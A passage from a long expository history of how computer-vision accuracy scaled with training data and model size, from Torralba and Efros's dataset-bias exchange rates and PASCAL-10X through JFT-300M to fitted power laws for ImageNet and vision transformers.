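Extrapolating from the machine results, the researchers thought that programs given more data would probably still not match people who could see the original photographs. They gave no number, and the prediction applied to classifiers with fixed features. The experiment could not test features that a program learns from images, and such features can improve with more data. People may owe their good features partly to the enormous number of images they see over a lifetime.

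*Human-Debugging of Machines* describes a follow-up experiment in which Parikh and Zitnick took a program that finds people in photographs and replaced one stage at a time with human judgements. The program improved most when humans identified the body parts in small patches of the image. This showed which stage was weakest, but not whether better features or more labelled body parts would have improved it.

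### What an image from another dataset is worth

A researcher who wanted more training images usually had to take them from another collection. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, measured how much less useful this made the images. They first trained a classifier to identify which of 12 well-known datasets an image came from. With 1,000 training images from each dataset, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. On cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars differed between datasets. For example, Caltech 101 mostly showed them from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

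They then trained programs on one dataset and tested them on others. For finding images that contain cars, AP averaged 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones. The size of the drop depended heavily on the training set. A classifier trained on Caltech 101 fell from 96.9% on its own test images to 26.7% on the other datasets, while one trained on PASCAL VOC fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%.

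Torralba and Efros expressed the loss as an exchange rate. If a detector needs n PASCAL cars or n/α LabelMe cars in training to reach the same score on PASCAL's test images, one LabelMe car is worth α PASCAL cars. They measured an α of 0.26. They guessed that a gain of perhaps 10 points of AP would take ten times the 1,250 cars in PASCAL, or 12,500. Dividing by 0.26 gives about 48,000 LabelMe cars, which they rounded to 50,000. All the exchange rates between different datasets were below 1, and a Caltech 101 car was worth nothing on PASCAL.

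Torralba and Efros also reported an early power law for photographs. The logarithm of 1 − AP fell linearly with the logarithm of n, with no sign of saturation. If 1 − AP counts as the error, this is a power law with an error floor of zero. For a detector that scores 60%, a gain of 10 points from a tenfold increase in data would mean an exponent of about 0.12. But Torralba and Efros published no exponent and did not test whether the line continued beyond the dataset sizes they measured. They also described performance as having an "annoying logarithmic dependency" on data, which is a different formula from a power law.

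If the exchange rate α is the same at every dataset size, using data from another source multiplies the error by a constant and leaves the exponent unchanged. For example, with an α of 0.26 and an exponent of 0.12, the error is about 18% higher at every size. A forecaster could then use another dataset to estimate the rate of improvement, but not the error itself. However, Torralba and Efros estimated each exchange rate by sliding one curve sideways until it lined up with another, which assumes that the exponents are equal.

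They still thought data was important, and credited the first breakthrough in face detection more to the availability of training faces than to advances in machine learning. Biased data could also be useful with a suitable method. In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012) trained a model with one set of weights shared by all datasets and a separate correction for each.

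### A PASCAL ten times larger

The best detection scores in the yearly PASCAL VOC contest rose markedly after 2006, and so did the number of training images. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, reports 4,332 images in 2008 and 11,540 in 2011, while the number of labelled motorbikes grew from 297 to 751. Scores and dataset size were well correlated, but the methods also changed every year. Everingham and colleagues later compared the entries from 2009 to 2012 on a common set of test images. This removed the effect of changing tests, but the entries had still used different amounts of training data.

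Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues kept to one family of methods and collected far more training data for it, to separate the effect of more data from that of better features and models. They published the work in *Do We Need More Training Data or Better Models for Object Detection?* (2012) and extended the analysis in *Do We Need More Training Data?* (2015). Their training set, PASCAL-10X, had 81,075 labelled objects in 11 categories, compared with 6,167 in the 2010 contest data.

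Images from another source might have been much less useful, so they copied the contest organisers' procedure for finding photographs on Flickr and checked the result. In a sample of horse pictures, for example, the horse had a rider in 25% of the new images and 29% of PASCAL's 2010 images. In PASCAL's 2007 images the share was 57.5%, so even the contest's own images had changed considerably in three years.

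The detectors used a standard feature called a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which counts edge directions in small cells of the image. A template assigns a weight to each count. The program slides the template across the image and reports an object wherever the weighted sum is high. Because a bus looks different from the front and from the side, a detector can use a mixture of several templates and take the highest score:

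score = the largest value of (w_m · φ + b_m) over all templates m

Here φ is the list of HOG counts, w_m is the list of weights in template m, and b_m is a constant that makes the template easier or harder to trigger. A support vector machine learned the weights for each template.

### When more faces made the detector worse

Zhu and colleagues' first result was that more training data could lower the score. Training a support vector machine involves balancing small weights against few and mild errors on the training examples. A setting called C determines how heavily the errors count. Choosing C is a form of regularisation, which limits how closely a program fits its training data. Because the method adds up the errors over all examples, doubling the number of faces without changing C makes the errors count for roughly twice as much, and the template begins to overfit.

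Most available detectors used one fixed value of the regularization parameter C. Zhu and colleagues found that a face template trained with a fixed C got worse as they added faces, but that more faces helped when they chose C on held-out examples for each training set size. Researchers who gave a standard detector more images without adjusting C could easily have concluded, wrongly, that more data didn't help.

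Mixing different views in one template also hurt performance. A template trained only on frontal faces beat one trained on a larger set of examples covering all views. The all-views template made more mistakes even on the training images, 900 compared with 470. The method penalises badly misclassified examples so heavily that a few outliers can distort the template.

After correcting for both problems, Zhu and colleagues varied the number of templates and the number of examples. Mixtures with more templates overfitted small training sets but performed better than smaller mixtures on large ones. For faces and buses, the gains became small beyond about ten templates with 100 examples each, or about 1,000 objects in total. Every category in PASCAL-10X had more objects than that.

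### Flat on one axis, rising on the other

For all 11 PASCAL categories, they measured the score with 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 objects, and with every object they had collected. At each size they kept the best of five mixtures, which had between one and 16 templates, so the model could grow with the data up to that limit.

In 2012, Zhu and colleagues plotted the scores against the number of objects on a linear axis. The curves rose steeply and then looked flat. The researchers wrote that performance saturated, and concluded that none of the models they had tested would "benefit greatly from more data". In 2015 they added a similar plot with a logarithmic axis, on which the scores rose in roughly straight lines, and they described "a diminishing return instead of true saturation".

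Both plots are accurate. Suppose a score rises by 7 points with every tenfold increase in data, from 50 objects to 500 and then to 5,000. On an ordinary axis that ends at 5,000, the first 7 points come in the first tenth of the plot and the next 7 are spread over the rest, so the curve seems to level off. On a logarithmic axis, the two gains look the same. Someone deciding whether to label another 1,000 motorbikes could reasonably call the curve flat, but a forecast over a much larger range depends heavily on whether the score is rising slowly or not at all.

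### A trillion motorbikes

Zhu and colleagues extended the steepest of the 11 lines, the one for motorbikes, and found that the detector would need 10^12 motorbikes to reach 95% AP. PASCAL-10X had 8,666, so they extrapolated over about eight orders of magnitude from measurements that covered just over two.

A forecast extrapolated this far is very sensitive to the slope. If the detector scored 40% with all 8,666 motorbikes, for example, it would need to gain another 55 points, or about 7 points for each tenfold increase in training data. With a slope of 8 points, it would need about 65 billion motorbikes, and with a slope of 6 points, about 13 trillion.

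The log-linear formula was also optimistic. If AP had risen from 33% to 40% over the last tenfold increase in data, a power law in 1 − AP with no floor, the form Torralba and Efros had reported, would have an exponent of about 0.05. On that curve, reaching 95% would take more than 10^26 motorbikes.

Nobody could collect either number of training examples. Zhu and colleagues wanted to test the popular idea that simple models with massive training sets might solve object detection, so the exact figure hardly mattered. They also acknowledged that 95% might be impossible with any amount of data, because HOG features discard image information that may sometimes be essential.

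### Ten billion faces

The other extrapolation compared two models that used the same features. A deformable part model has a separate template for each part of an object and lets the parts shift, with a penalty for unusual positions. Each arrangement of the parts is equivalent to one rigid template. According to Zhu and colleagues, a single deformable part model is therefore equivalent to about 10^20 rigid templates.

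Zhu and colleagues' mixture of rigid templates scored 76% AP with 900 training faces. A part-based model that also used HOG features scored 91% with fewer than 200, so the features could not be what limited the rigid templates. By extending the curve for rigid templates, Zhu and colleagues estimated that the templates would need 10^10 faces to match the part-based model. That is a gain of roughly 2 points for each tenfold increase in training data.

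An intermediate model helped explain the gap. It shared parts among its templates but allowed only the arrangements from the training set, and it scored 85%. Sharing parts therefore raised the score by 9 points, and allowing new arrangements added another 6. Zhu and colleagues argued that new arrangements matter because many shapes are rare, and even a large training set will miss some of them.

But the 91% model also had richer labels, because people had marked landmarks on each of its training faces. A part-based model that learned its parts without landmarks scored only 79%. The landmarks were extra data that a count of training faces leaves out.

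*Face Detection without Bells and Whistles* (Mathias, Benenson and colleagues, 2014) soon provided an approximate test of the forecast for faces. Mathias and colleagues trained detectors on about 15,000 faces and scored them on the same 205 photographs that Zhu and colleagues had used.

| Detector | Training faces | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid templates, Zhu and colleagues | 900 | 76% |
| Part-based model without landmarks, Zhu and colleagues | up to 900 | 79% |
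| Part-based model with landmarks, Zhu and colleagues | under 200 | 91% |
| Rigid templates, forecast by Zhu and colleagues | 10^10 | 91% |
| Rigid templates, Mathias and colleagues | about 15,000 | 97% |
| Part-based model without landmarks, Mathias and colleagues | about 15,000 | 97% |

Rigid templates thus exceeded 91% with less than a hundred-thousandth of the forecast number of faces. This does not refute the forecast, because the new templates also used colour and replaced the weighted sums with combinations of small decision trees. Mathias and colleagues had also revised the scoring to correct for differences in how datasets draw boxes around faces. Under the revised scoring, an earlier part-based model with landmarks scored 88%.

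Mathias and colleagues also measured how each of their detectors depended on the amount of training data, using a different set of test photographs. The part-based model reached 95% of its final score with 500 faces. The rigid templates did poorly with so few but kept improving with more, and the researchers expected them to gain from an even larger training set. The part-based model was the better choice with 500 faces, but either was a reasonable choice with 15,000.

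Small settings also affected scores. Detectors often draw several overlapping boxes around one face, and a threshold determines when they count as duplicates. Changing this threshold from its default raised the part-based model's score on those photographs from 83.8% to 90.3%. Zhu and colleagues' rigid templates would have needed about a thousand times as many training faces to improve by that much.

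### What learned features scored on PASCAL

Motorbike detection improved when the features changed. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced a detector called R-CNN, which picks out about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object and computes 4,096 features for each with a deep network. A support vector machine for each category then scores each region with a weighted sum of those features, much as the HOG templates did.

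On the 2010 PASCAL test, R-CNN averaged 53.7% AP over 20 categories, compared with 33.4% for a deformable part model. For motorbikes the scores were 69.0% and 51.2%. An older system that searched the same kind of regions but described them with hand-designed features averaged 35.1%, and this comparison best isolates the effect of the features.

Girshick and colleagues did not need more labelled motorbikes. At 7 points per tenfold increase, the rigid templates would have needed about 350 times as many to gain 18 points. But R-CNN did use far more data of another kind, because PASCAL was too small to train a large network and they pretrained it on the 1.2 million labelled images of the ImageNet contest. Adapting the network to detection added 8 points. The result therefore supports the case for both better features and more data, but does not show how much of the gain came from each.

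Detectors have since passed the 95% in the motorbike forecast. HyperAI's *Object Detection On Pascal Voc 2012* lists an average of 97.2% over all categories for the network InternImage-H. *InternImage* (2023) describes pretraining this network on 427 million public images. Even if every image had shown a motorbike, that would be less than a two-thousandth of 10^12.

### A learning curve belongs to a model

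The 10^12 figure assumed that the same kind of detector would keep improving at the same rate. Nobody has trained such a detector on anything close to a trillion motorbikes, so it would be unfair to call the figure a failed prediction. Zhu and colleagues measured a learning curve for mixtures of HOG templates, not for motorbike detection in general, and they noted that performance might depend on dataset size differently for other methods, including deep networks.

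Zhu and colleagues' general conclusion holds up well. They expected the largest gains to come from better representations and from learning algorithms that could "make efficient use of large datasets", and R-CNN fits that description. But R-CNN had been public for more than a year when the 2015 version of their paper appeared, so they were partly describing what had already happened. The 2012 version is a better test of their foresight. In it, they recommended sharing parts and building new templates from them, and stressed how much improvement was still possible with HOG features, but the larger gain came from replacing those features.

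Their results also complicate the ranking by Parikh and Zitnick, who had found that the choice of classifier mattered less than the choice of features. Changing the model while keeping the features fixed raised the face score by 15 points, more than most people would expect from that finding. Parikh and Zitnick had tested ten general-purpose classifiers, none of which could move the parts of an object around. Their ranking therefore depended on which algorithms they included as well as on how many examples they used.

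A learning curve for one model cannot show how many examples a task requires, because a better model may need far fewer. The curve may also omit the data that matters most. For example, a count of labelled motorbikes in PASCAL would not include the growth that mattered most for R-CNN, which was in ImageNet photographs, most of them of other things.

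## Dataset-size experiments with deep networks before late 2017

While networks grew from AlexNet's eight layers to more than 100, most researchers kept pretraining them on ImageNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues had expected bigger datasets to help, but few groups had one. The others could train on subsets of ImageNet and guess from the results how much more data would help. The groups with bigger datasets used web photographs, whose labels were far less reliable than ImageNet's.

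### Less of ImageNet

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, trained AlexNet on versions of ImageNet capped at between 1 and 1,300 images for each of the 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy was 38.4% with 250 images per category, 47.6% with 500, 54.1% with 1,000 and 55.2% with the whole training set. The last few points looked almost level on a plot with linear axes, and the researchers inferred that much more data would not improve AlexNet significantly.

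But the last step added at most 30% more images, and a gain of 1.1 points from 30% more data amounts to about 9.5 points per tenfold increase. Scores were still rising, though more slowly than between 500 and 1,000 images, when they rose at about 22 points per tenfold increase. The motorbike scores of Zhu and colleagues had seemed to level off on a linear axis for the same reason.

The small-data end of the curve would have misled a forecaster even more. With 5 to 100 images per category, training failed and the network did no better than guessing. A researcher with 100,000 labelled photographs might have concluded that AlexNet could not learn the task at all, although some of these runs might have worked with different training settings.

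Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, tested how much of ImageNet a network needs for pretraining. They pretrained AlexNet on 50 to 1,000 images per category, then adapted it to other tasks. On PASCAL detection, AP was 41.3% without pretraining, 49.8% with 125 images per category, 54.6% with 250, 57.0% with 500 and 58.3% with 1,000. Pretraining on an eighth of the images thus gave half of the full improvement. The last doubling added 1.3 points, while the same doubling had added 6.5 points to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet itself in the earlier experiment.

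The steepness of this curve is uncertain, because another comparison in the paper gives 52.5% for what seems to be the same 250-image setting. Still, Huh and colleagues had good evidence that gains on other tasks were shrinking. They also found that the choice of images mattered. They divided ImageNet into mostly inanimate and mostly living things. When they retrained only the last layer, a network pretrained on both halves did worse on each half than a network trained on that half alone. Training all the layers for longer reversed this result for the inanimate half but not for the living half.

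They offered several possible explanations. AlexNet might be too small to use more data, the test tasks might be too similar to ImageNet, or researchers might have overestimated how much data is needed to learn good features. In the last case, beating ImageNet features with a far larger collection would be "much harder than once thought".

### A hundred million Flickr photographs

In *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data* (2015), Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues trained networks on about 99 million Flickr photographs to predict the words in each photograph's title, caption and hashtags. These words cost nothing to collect, but many have little to do with the picture. In one caption, for example, the photographer complained about how heavy their old camera was.

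Joulin and colleagues trained AlexNet on different numbers of photographs to predict words from a vocabulary of 1,000. Its predictions kept improving well past 1 million photographs and levelled out after about 50 million. The researchers also fed the network's features to simple classifiers for other tasks, and found that good features required tens of millions of photographs.

Even then, Flickr features were at best roughly as good as ImageNet features. On PASCAL image classification, AlexNet's mean average precision was 62.4% after training on Flickr and 59.8% after training on ImageNet. GoogLeNet, a newer and deeper network, scored 73.2% with Flickr and 77.1% with ImageNet. In the terms Torralba and Efros had used for cars, a captioned Flickr photograph was worth perhaps a few hundredths of an ImageNet one.

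The network that did better on ImageNet thus gained less from the Flickr photographs, and Joulin and colleagues suspected that both networks had too little capacity for such complicated data. If so, the levelling-out at 50 million photographs reflected AlexNet's limited capacity rather than a general limit on what networks could learn from photographs.

### Faces by the hundred million

The other area with very large training sets was face recognition, where the task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. *FaceNet* (2015), from Google, describes networks trained on 100 to 200 million faces and compares four dataset sizes. The score is the share of same-person pairs that the network accepts at a fixed, low rate of false matches.

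| Training images | Same-person pairs accepted |
|---|---|
| 2.6 million | 76.3% |
| 26 million | 85.1% |
| 52 million | 85.1% |
| 260 million | 86.2% |

The first tenfold increase, to 26 million images, cut the error from 23.7% to 14.9%, a 37% reduction (the text of *FaceNet* gives 60%, which does not match these figures). If error follows a power law with no floor, this implies an exponent of about 0.20. Extended to 260 million images, that power law predicts an error of 9.4%. The measured error was 13.8%, only about one percentage point lower than at 26 million.

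The researchers trained one of their smaller networks for 700 hours at every dataset size, so it had far less time per image at 260 million images than at 2.6 million. They thought that larger networks might benefit more from the extra faces, but did not test this.

Comparisons between different face systems are harder to interpret. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, then the standard test, *Do We Really Need to Collect Millions of Faces* (2016) lists scores of 98.87% for FaceNet, trained on 200 million images, and 98.95% for another system trained on 2.6 million. With scores this close to 100%, the test could show little benefit from more data. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2016) used a harder test, in which a program had to find the right person among up to a million other faces. Systems that scored above 95% on the older test identified only 35 to 75% of people correctly on this one. Systems with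 larger training sets tended to do better. However, on one of the two sets of test faces, a system trained on 18 million photographs compared well with FaceNet, which by then had been trained on more than 500 million.

*Web-Scale Training for Face Identification* (2015), a paper from Facebook, also reported that performance can saturate as the training set grows, "in contrast to the common wisdom". As a remedy, it proposed using an already trained network to choose training examples instead of drawing them at random. If this works, the plateau came partly from which faces the researchers added.

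### Three hundred million images

In July 2017, Sun and colleagues published the first broad test of pretraining on hundreds of millions of general photographs. They used JFT-300M, which their employer, Google, had built from data related to its image search. An algorithm labeled the 300 million images using web text, links between pages and user feedback, keeping 375 million of more than a billion candidate labels. The labels it kept covered 18,291 categories.

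About 20% of the labels were wrong. Some pictures of tortoiseshell glasses, for example, were labeled "tortoise". The categories also varied widely in size, with more than 2 million images of flowers but only 131 of train conductors.

Sun and colleagues mainly used ResNet-101, a 101-layer residual network. Residual networks have shortcut connections between layers, which make very deep networks easier to train. In two months of training on 50 GPUs, the network made only four of the ten scheduled passes over the images.

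After further training on ImageNet, the network reached 79.2% top-1 accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. Its error was about 8% lower, although the pretraining set was about 250 times the size of ImageNet. Detection on PASCAL improved more, from 76.3% to 81.4% AP. On COCO, a detection dataset of everyday scenes scored with a stricter form of AP, the official test score rose from 34.3% to 36.7%. Scores for outlining objects and for locating people's joints rose by about 2 points each.

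Sun and colleagues found that JFT-300M contained near-duplicates of 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images and 1,648 of the 8,000 COCO test images they used. When they removed those test images, no score in their comparison changed by more than 0.3 points, so memorised test images do not explain the gains.

### The log-linear claim

They also pretrained ResNet-101 on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images to see how the benefit depended on the number of images. Scores for detecting and outlining objects both rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number. The paper gives exact COCO scores for two of the four sizes, 31.9% for 30 million images and 36.8% for 300 million, which is a gain of 4.9 points for a tenfold increase.

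The first version of the paper enthusiastically reported that performance "increases linearly with orders of magnitude" of training data, with no plateau observed even at 300 million images. In the revised version, performance "increases logarithmically", the list of findings no longer mentions the lack of a plateau, and the discussion describes only "modest performance improvements" for exponential increases in data. The measurements had not changed, and the two descriptions are mathematically the same. However, the word "linearly" could easily lead a reader to expect ten times the gain from ten times the data, and the revised wording rules this out.

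The revision also changed the account of what other researchers believed. In both versions, Sun and colleagues report from their correspondence that everyone expected some gain from a dramatically larger dataset. The later version adds that people expected the marginal gain to decrease. Even in 2017, then, the consensus they describe was that more data would improve results, but it included no estimate of the rate.

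The measured rate combines the effect of more images with the effect of more training, and neither version separates them. Each network made four passes over its subset, so a network with ten times as many images also had ten times as much training. The table counts the images each network processed during pretraining, including repeats.

| Pretraining set | Passes | Images processed | COCO AP |
|---|---|---|---|
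| JFT, 30 million | 4 | 120 million | 31.9% |
| JFT, 300 million | 1.3 | about 380 million | 35.0% |
| JFT, 300 million | 2.6 | about 770 million | 36.1% |
| JFT, 300 million | 4 | about 1.15 billion | 36.8% |
| ImageNet, 1.2 million | 150 | 160 to 180 million | 34.5% |

After 1.3 passes, the network had processed the whole collection. The next 1.8 points came from training three times as long on the same images, a rate of about 3.8 points for ten times as much training. If longer training had helped the 30-million-image subset equally, only about 1 point of the 4.9-point difference would have come from data and the rest from training. Longer training probably helps less on a smaller set, because the network gets more repeats and fewer new examples, so data probably accounted for more than 1 point, though the experiment doesn't show how much more.

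In the Google blog post *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Gupta (2017) argued that the results underestimate the value of data because the team had chosen its training settings from experience with 1 million images. The scores were plausibly too low for this reason, but the slope was not necessarily too shallow. It was too steep if four passes left the smallest subsets furthest from their best scores.

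In the table, pretraining on ImageNet beat pretraining on 30 million JFT images by 2.6 points, with a similar amount of training and a twenty-fifth of the images. Restricting the JFT images to ImageNet's categories did not help, since a network pretrained on 30 million such images scored 31.2%. ImageNet's hand-checked labels, or the way people had selected its photographs, apparently mattered more than a large difference in the number of images.

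### Deeper networks gained more

Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison between ImageNet and the full JFT-300M with networks of three depths.

| Network | COCO AP after ImageNet | COCO AP after JFT-300M | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.6% | 33.5% | 1.9 points |
| ResNet-101 | 34.5% | 36.8% | 2.3 points |
| ResNet-152 | 34.7% | 37.7% | 3.0 points |

The paper gives the gain for ResNet-50 more exactly as 1.87 points. With ImageNet pretraining, going from 101 to 152 layers added only 0.2 points, so a researcher could have concluded that deeper networks no longer helped. With JFT-300M, the same change added 0.9 points. These are small differences between what seem to be single training runs, but the gain rises at each step.

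Credit for progress is hard to divide between data and models because some gains require both. Upgrading ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 added 3.1 points with the small dataset and 4.2 with the large one. The extra 1.1 points required both the larger network and the larger dataset, so assigning them to either one would be arbitrary. A learning curve measured with a small network can therefore understate the value of data for a larger one.

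### Why the Flickr curve levelled out

Sun and colleagues offered two explanations for the earlier plateau. The first was that the Flickr photographs came from a single website and had noisier labels and a bigger vocabulary, while JFT-300M drew on the whole web. "More importantly", they wrote, the earlier study had used smaller networks. They loosely described that study as showing a plateau in detection with the AlexNet or VGG networks, but Joulin and colleagues had tested word prediction and classification with AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The point about vocabulary also does not fit the learning curves, which used 1,000 words, far fewer than the 18,291 categories of JFT-300M.

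In April 2017, Gross, Ranzato and Szlam (2017) had already tested the second explanation more directly in *Hard Mixtures of Experts for Large Scale Weakly Supervised Vision*, by training larger networks on the same Flickr collection. They first trained an ordinary residual network and used its features to sort the photographs into clusters. Then they trained a separate "expert" network on each cluster. Each new photograph goes to just one expert, so the system has up to 100 times as many adjustable parameters but takes only about twice as much computation to run.

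The ordinary networks were underfitting, meaning that they could not fit even their training photographs. An 18-layer network had a loss of 7.78 on both training and test photographs. Equal losses indicate that the network has not memorised incidental details that more photographs could correct, so more of the same data can hardly help. With ten guesses per photograph, this network recovered 8.0% of the tags, a 50-layer network recovered 8.9%, and a mixture with 100 experts recovered 14.8%.

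On ImageNet's 1.2 million images, a mixture with 50 experts lowered top-1 error only from 30.6% to 30.4%. The extra capacity was very useful with a hundred million images, but Gross and colleagues warned that photographs by the same user could appear in both the training and test sets, so some of that improvement may have come from memorising particular events.

The larger system's features gave mixed results on other tasks. They raised accuracy on bird species from 21.3% to 33.7% and on ImageNet categories from 36.9% to 42.1%, but lowered it on sports from 84.4% to 78.3%. A single ordinary network trained on ImageNet still had better features than any of the networks trained on Flickr.

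The evidence therefore favors limited network capacity as the reason the word-prediction curve went flat. Noisy labels alone do not seem to cause a plateau, since JFT-300M had many of them and scores kept rising. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) later pretrained large networks to predict hashtags on billions of social media images and reached 85.4% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the highest reported at the time. Data quality better explains why Flickr features lagged behind ImageNet features at a given dataset size. Nobody had yet separated the two causes by training one large network on growing subsets of both collections.

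### What the slope could predict

Someone who had read only the studies from 2014 to 2016 would probably have forecast small gains from a much larger dataset. AlexNet seemed close to its limit on ImageNet, pretraining gains were shrinking, and the Flickr and face curves had both flattened. They would have been right that more data would help, but would probably have underestimated the rate of improvement for deeper networks.

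The 2017 results supplied a better rate, but it applied only to ResNet-101 features pretrained for four passes on Google's images and then adapted to a particular task. Sun and colleagues did not fit an exponent or hold back the largest subset to test an extrapolation. The choice of formula would have mattered little at first. From the two published COCO scores, a straight line predicts 41.7% AP at 3 billion images, while a power law with no error floor has an exponent of about 0.03 and predicts 41.3%. Two points are too few to show whether the error was leveling off above zero.

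The value of pretraining also depends on how much data and training the second task provides. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018) reports that detectors without pretraining caught up with pretrained ones on COCO, even when trained on only 35,000 images. They did not catch up when trained on 1,000 COCO images or on PASCAL. A slope measured after pretraining therefore partly reflects the second task's data and training.

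Gupta proposed testing collections of more than 1 billion images next but did not name an expected score. Extending the straight line to 1 billion images would have predicted a score of about 39.4% AP for ResNet-101 on COCO, which others could have checked.

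## The formal scaling laws measured for images since 2017

In December 2017, five months after Sun and colleagues described their log-linear trend, Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu published power laws with explicit exponents for ImageNet. They wanted to estimate how much data and computing power a given accuracy would require. Later teams added model size to the formula, extended the measurements to billions of images, and checked the fitted curves against training runs they had left out of the fit.

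### Fitting ImageNet at Baidu

Hestness and colleagues trained residual networks on subsets of ImageNet with 1 to 800 images in each of the 1,000 categories. For each subset, they searched for the best network among designs with 10 to 200 layers and 89,000 to 121 million adjustable parameters, then plotted the best results as a learning curve. A curve for one fixed network would have flattened once the network ran out of capacity, as AlexNet's probably did on Flickr photographs.

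With fewer than about 25 ImageNet images per category, the networks barely beat random guessing, which has a top-1 error of 99.9%. With more images, top-1 error followed a power law with an exponent of 0.309, so it roughly halved with each tenfold increase in data. The power law covers about 25,000 to 800,000 images, a roughly 32-fold range. Hestness and colleagues reported that none of their real tasks had reached an error floor. If ImageNet has a small floor that the fit left out, the true exponent is somewhat larger.

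In the 2014 experiment by Yosinski and colleagues, AlexNet still did no better than guessing with 100 images per category, so the dataset size at which learning begins depends on the training method. Hestness and colleagues warn that badly tuned networks can still do no better than guessing even with enough data.

The number of parameters in the best network grew as n^0.573, so ten times as much data needed about 3.7 times as many parameters. In 2015, Lipton had asked what to do with a dataset 100 times the size of ImageNet. On this trend, the best network for it would be about 14 times as large, although Hestness and colleagues had not tested the trend at that size.

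### Why top-1 and top-5 errors have different exponents

For the same networks and images, the exponent was 0.488 for top-5 error and 0.35 for cross-entropy, a score based on the probability the network assigns to the right label. A tenfold increase in data leaves 49% of the top-1 error and 33% of the top-5 error.

Top-5 error can never exceed top-1 error, because a correct first guess is also among the first five. If top-5 error had the smaller exponent, its curve would eventually rise above the top-1 curve, so its exponent must be at least as large. It need not be much larger, however, and Hestness and colleagues did not explain the size of the gap. One plausible reason is that a network can learn to narrow the choice to a few similar categories, such as several breeds of terrier, from a moderate number of images, but needs many more to choose among them.

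If both power laws hold, top-5 error falls to a third whenever top-1 error halves. The rate of improvement therefore depends on the error measure. The ImageNet contest ranked entries by top-5 error, while many later papers report top-1, so a forecaster who mixed the two series would get the rate wrong.

Hestness and colleagues measured how fast error fell with more training data for one dataset and one family of networks. They did not hold out the largest subsets to test whether a curve fitted to the smaller ones could predict their error.

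### One formula for data and model size

In 2019 Jonathan Rosenfeld, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three co-authors made that test. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (Rosenfeld, 2021) describes the work in full. The team trained networks on six image datasets and three text datasets, combining several amounts of data with several model sizes for each. For ImageNet they started from a network with 25.5 million parameters and narrowed its layers until it had 1/4,096 as many. They also cut the training set in half repeatedly, down to 1/64 of its full size. They kept all other training settings fixed so that a forecast for a large network would not require a new search for good settings.

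When the amount of data was fixed, error fell as a power law in model size and then levelled off at a height that depended on the data. When model size was fixed, error behaved the same way as the data grew. The simplest formula with both properties is a sum:

s = n^(−β) + b × m^(−γ) + c

Here m is the number of parameters, γ is the exponent for model size, b converts between the two scales, and c sets the floor. The sum grows without limit as n or m approaches zero, but a network's error should not exceed the guessing level, g. The team therefore converted s into an error with a second formula:

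error = g × s / √(s² + η²)

When s is much larger than the constant η, the fraction is close to 1 and the error is close to g. When s is much smaller than η, the error is approximately (g/η) × s, which is a power law in data plus a power law in model size plus a floor. Rosenfeld chose this way of joining the two regions for convenience and did not derive it from theory.

Because the error is a sum, a network of fixed size saturates as data grows. Suppose that an error of 20% consists of 8 points from limited data, 8 from limited model size and an irreducible floor of 4, and that both exponents are 0.30. Ten times as much data reduces the error to 16%, and a hundred times as much reduces it to 14%. No amount of data brings it below 12% unless the network grows too. Ten times as much data combined with ten times as many parameters reduces it to 12%.

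The formula missed the measured errors by less than 2% of their value on average when fitted to all the ImageNet runs. In a harder test, Rosenfeld and co-authors fitted it only to networks with up to 1/16 of the parameters (about 1.6 million) and training sets with up to 1/8 of the images (about 150,000), then predicted the errors of all the larger runs. The average relative difference was 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. For a network with a true error of 25%, a difference of 4.5% is about one percentage point.

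This successfully predicted the performance level for photographs, and it allowed for changes in both data and model size. But it extrapolated to only eight times as much data, only slightly more than the factor of six that Cortes and colleagues had checked with digits in 1993. It also failed when too many of the small runs performed close to chance, so someone with 10,000 photographs in 1,000 categories could not have used it.

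Klug and Heckel (2023), in *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction*, also object that when only the data or only the network grows, the curve soon levels off because the other is fixed. They argue that laws measured while both grow predict better.

### Three billion images and a curve with two bends

For *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Xiaohua Zhai and three colleagues at Google enlarged both the networks and the training sets. The networks were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn which patches to combine. They had 5 million to 2 billion parameters, and the training sets had 1 million to 3 billion images. To score a pretrained network, the team usually froze it and fitted a simple classifier to ten labelled images from each ImageNet category.

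They plotted the lowest error against compute. Over more than two factors of ten, the points followed a power law, but the curve bent away from it at both ends. They described it with a formula that is, in the notation used for learning curves,

error = a + b × (C + d)^(−β)

where C is compute. The floor, a, produces the bend at the high end, where even the largest networks did not approach zero error. The shift, d, produces the bend at the low end. Without it, the formula would give an infinite error at zero compute, whereas a network that has hardly trained still gets some answers right by chance. With it, the error at C = 0 is a + b × d^(−β), a finite number. Once C is much larger than d, the shift no longer matters.

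Dataset size, network size and training time all change along the curve, so the exponent in this formula doesn't measure the effect of data alone. The separate comparisons show that effect more clearly. L/16, a fairly large network, could not get below 27% error after pretraining on 30 million images, but reached 19% with the larger collections. The smallest network had the same error whichever collection the team used. Only the largest networks improved when the collection grew from 1 billion to 3 billion images.

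These results do not fit a formula that simply adds a data term and a model term, because under such a formula extra data would lower a small network's error by as many points as a large network's. However, Rosenfeld's team trained directly on each task, whereas the Google team pretrained on other images. At least for pretraining, the value of more images seems to depend on the size of the network, as Sun and colleagues' comparison of network depths had already suggested.

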